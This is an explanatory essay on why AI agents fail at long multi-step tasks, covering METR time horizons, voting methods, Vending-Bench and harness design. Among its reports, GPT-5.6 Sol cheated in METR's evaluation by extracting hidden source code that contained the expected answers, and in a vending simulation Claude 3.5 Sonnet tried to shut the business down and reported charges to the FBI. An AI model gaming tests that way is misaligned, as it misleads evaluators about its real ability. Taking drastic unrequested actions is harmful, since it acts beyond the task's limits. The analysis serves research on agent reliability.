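A task can be nearly all easy steps and still contain one that the model usually gets wrong. Suppose it takes 143 steps, and the model is 99.99% accurate on 142 of them but only 40% accurate on the last. Voting with a lead of three then chooses the right answer on the hard step only 23% of the time, and increasing the lead to ten reduces this to 2%. Because the model's average accuracy is 99.6%, the voting formula applied to that average would wrongly predict almost certain success with a lead of three.

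Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that a few steps in Checkers Jumping are much harder for models than the rest. They put the solution method in the prompt and asked for one move per call, as MAKER does. In Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them once there were 12 checkers on each side. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, had similarly hard steps with 15 on each side.

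These steps don't seem inherently hard, because different models struggled with mostly different ones. Length isn't the main cause of failure either. With voting, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 20% of runs with 13 checkers on each side, 100% with 14, and 96% with 16. A shorter puzzle can be harder if it contains a position that the model misjudges.

Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, first has the model generate the next move several times, and accepts the move if all the answers agree. Otherwise, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. LEAD keeps only the sequences that match the moves already made, and chooses the current move by a vote among them. A wrong move may lead to an impossible position a few moves later, so writing out those moves can reveal the mistake. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

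| Checkers on each side | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

So a little context can help, even though a long history full of mistakes hurts. When GPT-5.2 got the first of its eight moves right, it usually got the rest right too. This looks like self-conditioning in reverse, with correct steps making later correct steps more likely.

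LEAD still fails if the model is consistently wrong, because it accepts any unanimous answer. If o4-mini makes the same mistake 90% of the time on some step, all 12 answers will contain that mistake in 28% of runs. Asking several different models might work better on such steps, since their weaknesses overlap so little.

### Machines with up to 13 stages

Few real tasks divide into steps as simple as moving a disk. *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on chain-reaction machines, in which a ball might roll down a ramp, knock over a row of dominoes and tip a seesaw. Given a picture of such a machine, the model must write a program that builds it in 3D and sets it in motion. The machines have between 4 and 13 stages, and another model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores each stage from 0 to 10 on how well it works and triggers the next.

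Nearly all the programs from the best systems ran, but the machines often didn't work properly. GPT-6 Astra averaged 5.25 inside Codex CLI, a tool that lets a model run and revise its code, and 2.47 when it wrote the program in one go and had only technical errors fixed afterwards. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 4.08 with a similar tool and 1.84 without one.

Scores also fell as the machines got longer. At 13 stages, Fable 5.1 with its tool and Astra without one scored about a fifth as high as they did on short machines. Astra in Codex CLI declined least.

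The individual stages probably got worse in longer machines. Some decline would be expected even if every stage worked equally often, because a ball that gets stuck never reaches the later stages. But stuck balls alone can't easily account for a drop to a fifth. If every stage had the same chance of working and each failure stopped everything after it, the average score per stage at 13 stages would be at least 4/13, or about 31%, of the average at four. A decline in the individual stages is plausible because every added part has to fit into the same space as the others, so the steps are neither easy nor independent.

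Comparing Astra with and without Codex CLI suggests that being able to run and correct a program matters more as the task gets longer. But Peng and colleagues also used Astra in Codex CLI to assemble the reference machines for this test, which may have given that system an advantage.

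## Agents on tasks that last hours or months

The machines in ExeWorldBench have a known number of stages, but most real work has no agreed list of steps to count. METR, a research non-profit, therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a person.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. One of the shortest is to pick the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person about three seconds. Another, which takes about an hour, is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, using only examples to work out the rules. An eight-hour task is to make a trading program run 30 times faster.

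METR pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions as the AI agents. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. An agent then tries each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

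P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time, and h and β are fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the human time at which the same curve crosses 80%.

A time horizon therefore describes the difficulty of tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon did not necessarily work, or keep to one plan, for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write working code on the first try. METR also excludes jobs that are long only because they repeat a short task. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

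The time horizon also depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than its maintainers. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to what a newly hired freelancer can do in two hours than to what an experienced employee can.

### From minutes to a working week

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and has grown faster since. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

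The largest figures are also the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few tasks to show where its limit lies. Cotra (2026) adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the human times for long tasks are more often estimates. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used until the autumn take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

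Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. While evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's time horizon is either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts.

METR published a revised measurement on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, so they are better read as rough.

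Success on some of the new tasks is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Horizons look much shorter on real work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, puts the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for tasks at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to the code. Naam mentions an estimate that this could account for a factor of up to ten, which would still leave the METR-based estimates three or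 four times longer.

### Testing the half-life model

A simple model could turn one horizon into a prediction for every other length and success rate. Toby Ord proposed one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each second. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

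S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is again the 50% horizon. This is the step-accuracy formula with minutes in place of steps. A task twice as long as the horizon has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has a 12.5% chance.

Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives a predicted 80% horizon of t = h log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists horizons for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

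| | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The half-life model overestimates success on short tasks in both cases. The same error appears in earlier results from Kwa and colleagues, who found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the model always predicts a factor of 3.1.

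The half-life model also seems too pessimistic about long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If the second group takes about twice as long as the first, the model predicts a success rate of 0.46², or 21%, on the longer tasks. In March, the success rates were 23% and 13%, and the model predicts 5% for the longer tasks.

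One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 37 minutes on the harder half of tasks and never fails on the easier half. Its overall success rate is then 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, which matches Opus 4.5 at both points. Real tasks don't divide so neatly into two groups, but the example shows that the half-life model could hold for every task without describing the average success rate.

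Alternatively, the failure rate could fall during a task. An agent might be most likely to go wrong at the start, while it is working out what to do, and become more reliable once it has code that runs. A more general formula allows for this:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ).

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. A κ of about 0.48 fits both horizons of Opus 4.5 and implies that the failure rate four hours into a task is about half the rate one hour in.

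Both explanations can produce the same curve, because METR compares tasks of different lengths and scores only the result, not when an agent made the mistake that made it fail. But other good evidence shows that difficulty varies. On METR's tasks that last between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all six of the usual runs on only about one task in 64.

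A later paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), also weakens the assumption that difficulty rises smoothly with the time a task takes humans. It refitted METR's data with a flexible curve and let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, which predicted held-out results better. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes turned out to be hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both fall near the end of this flat stretch, where a small change in success rate moves the horizon a lot.

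Varied difficulty is therefore part of the explanation, but a changing failure rate may be too. Agents can also recover from mistakes, which the half-life model leaves out. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed attempts and found that GPT-4 had repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. Half of the o1 failures they read came from giving up too early. To measure how the failure rate changes, researchers would have to run the same long tasks many times and record where each run went wrong.

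### A simulated vending-machine business

Researchers can watch an agent go wrong over time by having it run a simulated business. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put language models in charge of a vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It emails wholesalers to order stock, sets prices, and sends a helper to refill the machine and collect the cash. Each day's work is easy, but a run can last for 2,000 messages and use more than 20 million tokens.

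Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 across five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run it lost money, and all the other models had runs like this too. Some forgot orders, and some assumed goods had arrived because the expected delivery date had come.

These small mistakes could lead to much stranger behaviour. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent the helper to stock goods that had not arrived, concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model reported the charges to the FBI as a crime. Models rarely recovered from such breakdowns.

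Backlund and Petersson concluded that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns. The agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens and had to save anything older in notes or a database, but the day this memory filled up had almost no relation to the day sales stopped (a correlation of 0.17). This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse when the memory is full, but it doesn't rule out forgetting, because an agent may need a lost fact only weeks later. The premature restocking is more convincing evidence, because the agent had the delivery date but misread what it meant, then treated its own false conclusion as a fact.

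*Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and adds late deliveries and suppliers who overcharge. Andon Labs reported an average final balance of about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and about $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. An agent that spent months in a breakdown could hardly multiply its money like this. But Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The remaining gap probably has more to do with finding cheap suppliers and choosing what to sell than with staying on task.

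### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An agent that fails a long task may have pursued the wrong aim throughout, or it may not have pursued any aim consistently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish these cases by giving a model the same problem many times.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an average squared error of 100, and all of it is bias, a mistake that the model repeats every time. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers are right on average. Its error is all variance, meaning that it comes from differences between attempts. In general,

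error = bias² + variance,

and Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. The first model has an incoherence of 0 and the second an incoherence of 1. They use similar measures for answers that are not numbers.

In tests on multiple-choice science questions, programming tasks and questions about how a model would behave, reasoning models became more incoherent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy problems, but on hard ones they were often only as coherent as smaller models, or less coherent. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curve. Their bias fell faster than their variance as network size increased.

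Difficulty could explain part of the effect of length, because models reason for longer on harder problems. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and the longer ones were still more incoherent. Even so, the length may not cause the incoherence, because a model that is already confused may write more.

The definition can also make a better model look worse. If a larger model reduces squared bias from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, its total error falls from 100 to 20 and it becomes more consistent, but its incoherence rises from 20% to 50%. The finding that large models can be more incoherent therefore describes only the errors that remain, and there may be far fewer of them.

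A more basic objection is that this measure of incoherence doesn't capture whether an agent is consistent within a run. An agent could adopt a different wrong goal in each attempt and count as incoherent, even if it pursued each goal consistently for hours. But an agent that drifted off the task in the same way every time would have low incoherence.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that it fails many tasks on every attempt. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, and GPT-5 succeeds half the time on tasks with mixed results, variance accounts for only a sixth of the error on tasks of about two hours. But six failed attempts at a task may fail for different reasons, which a pass-or-fail score does not record.

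This distinction affects which remedies can help. Voting removes variance, as it did for most moves in Tower of Hanoi, but not bias. It is also harder to use on an agent that acts in the world, because the agent can't send several versions of an email and then choose one by majority vote.

### Dividing a long task into short calls

A language model always works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, stores its results and selects the text it receives on each call. In a standard harness, each call includes the whole history so far. The model therefore has to handle longer and stranger inputs as a task goes on, including its own earlier mistakes.

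*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies an alternative called a Recursive Language Model. This harness keeps the source material in a file outside the model. The main model writes a short program that cuts the material into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of a model and combines the answers. Each copy gets only a small, familiar problem, even if the whole task is much longer than anything in training.

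A Qwen3 model was trained with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In one task, the model classifies many short pieces of text and answers questions about the totals. The text was 32,000 tokens long in training and 256,000 in the test. Without a recursive harness to divide the work, the model often did better in training but much worse on the longer tests. With the harness, its scores on the long versions rose along with its scores on the short ones.

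The reason is that the same program can go through a list and run the same query on each item, whether the list has 100 items or 10,000. Being able to call other agents is not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues also tested a harness called Pi that allows this, but the model sometimes learned to read a fixed set of sections or to write out long lists by hand, which worked on short documents and failed on long ones. A third harness let the model write programs but not call other models from them. With this harness, the model did well on tasks that code alone could solve, such as following links in a graph, but struggled when a model had to read every piece.

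The approach carried over to new subjects. A model that had learned to find essays with a similar writing style also got better at finding similar maths problems, because both tasks involve comparing and ranking many items. This is compositional generalisation at the level of the whole system, because the main model reuses a way of dividing the work and the smaller calls use abilities the model already had.

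But these tasks are long mainly because they involve a lot of text. METR says that searching for needles in a 10-million-word haystack is not really a long task, since many people could search different parts at once. One of the six tasks, the one with the 64-fold increase, involves almost exactly this kind of search. The results are good evidence that a harness can extend work that divides into independent parts, but much weaker evidence about a week of work in which each part depends on the last.

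Software projects fall in between. After each part, an agent can save its code and a progress note, run tests, and let a fresh copy of itself continue from the saved files. If a part fails its tests, the harness can restore the last working version and try again.

An agent with a half-life of four hours completes an eight-hour task in a single run 25% of the time. If the task were divided into eight one-hour parts, with a test after each part and up to three attempts at each, the same agent would do much better. One attempt at a part succeeds 84% of the time, so all three fail only 0.4% of the time. The agent would then complete all eight parts about 97% of the time, with no change in its abilities.

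This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If each part has a 5% chance of being one that the agent always fails, as happened with a third of the tasks in the GPT-5 example, restarts can't raise the overall success rate above 66%. The tests also have to be sound. If an agent cheats on a test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation, everything built on that part depends on faulty work.

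### What still needs a view of the whole

A model may need to hold very little of a long task internally at once. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning. Frontier models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, which has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. With written reasoning and tools, the older GPT-5 had a horizon of more than two hours on METR's tasks. The figures are only roughly comparable because the tasks differ, but most of the extra length evidently depends on text and files that the model can consult again.

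Notes can preserve a plan, but some part of the system still has to make the plan and notice when it no longer fits. METR's example of a genuinely long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A fresh copy of the model can read a list of past repairs, but can use it only if an earlier copy recorded the right details before anyone knew which would matter.

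Dividing a task into parts is another decision about the whole task. Two parts of a program can each pass their own tests and still fail together because they store dates in different formats. A test of the complete program would catch this, but someone has to think of writing it. An early choice, such as how to organise a database, can also make a part impossible to complete many hours later, much as an early push can make a Sokoban level unsolvable. Restarting the failed part does not help, because the mistake was made earlier.

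OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, where the agent can repeatedly check the same few measurements. They succeeded on 35% of tasks that involved launching one and 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. These types of task also differ in other ways, including how long they take, so the comparison does not isolate the need for an overall view. A better test would keep the project and the total amount of work the same and vary only how strongly the parts depend on one another.
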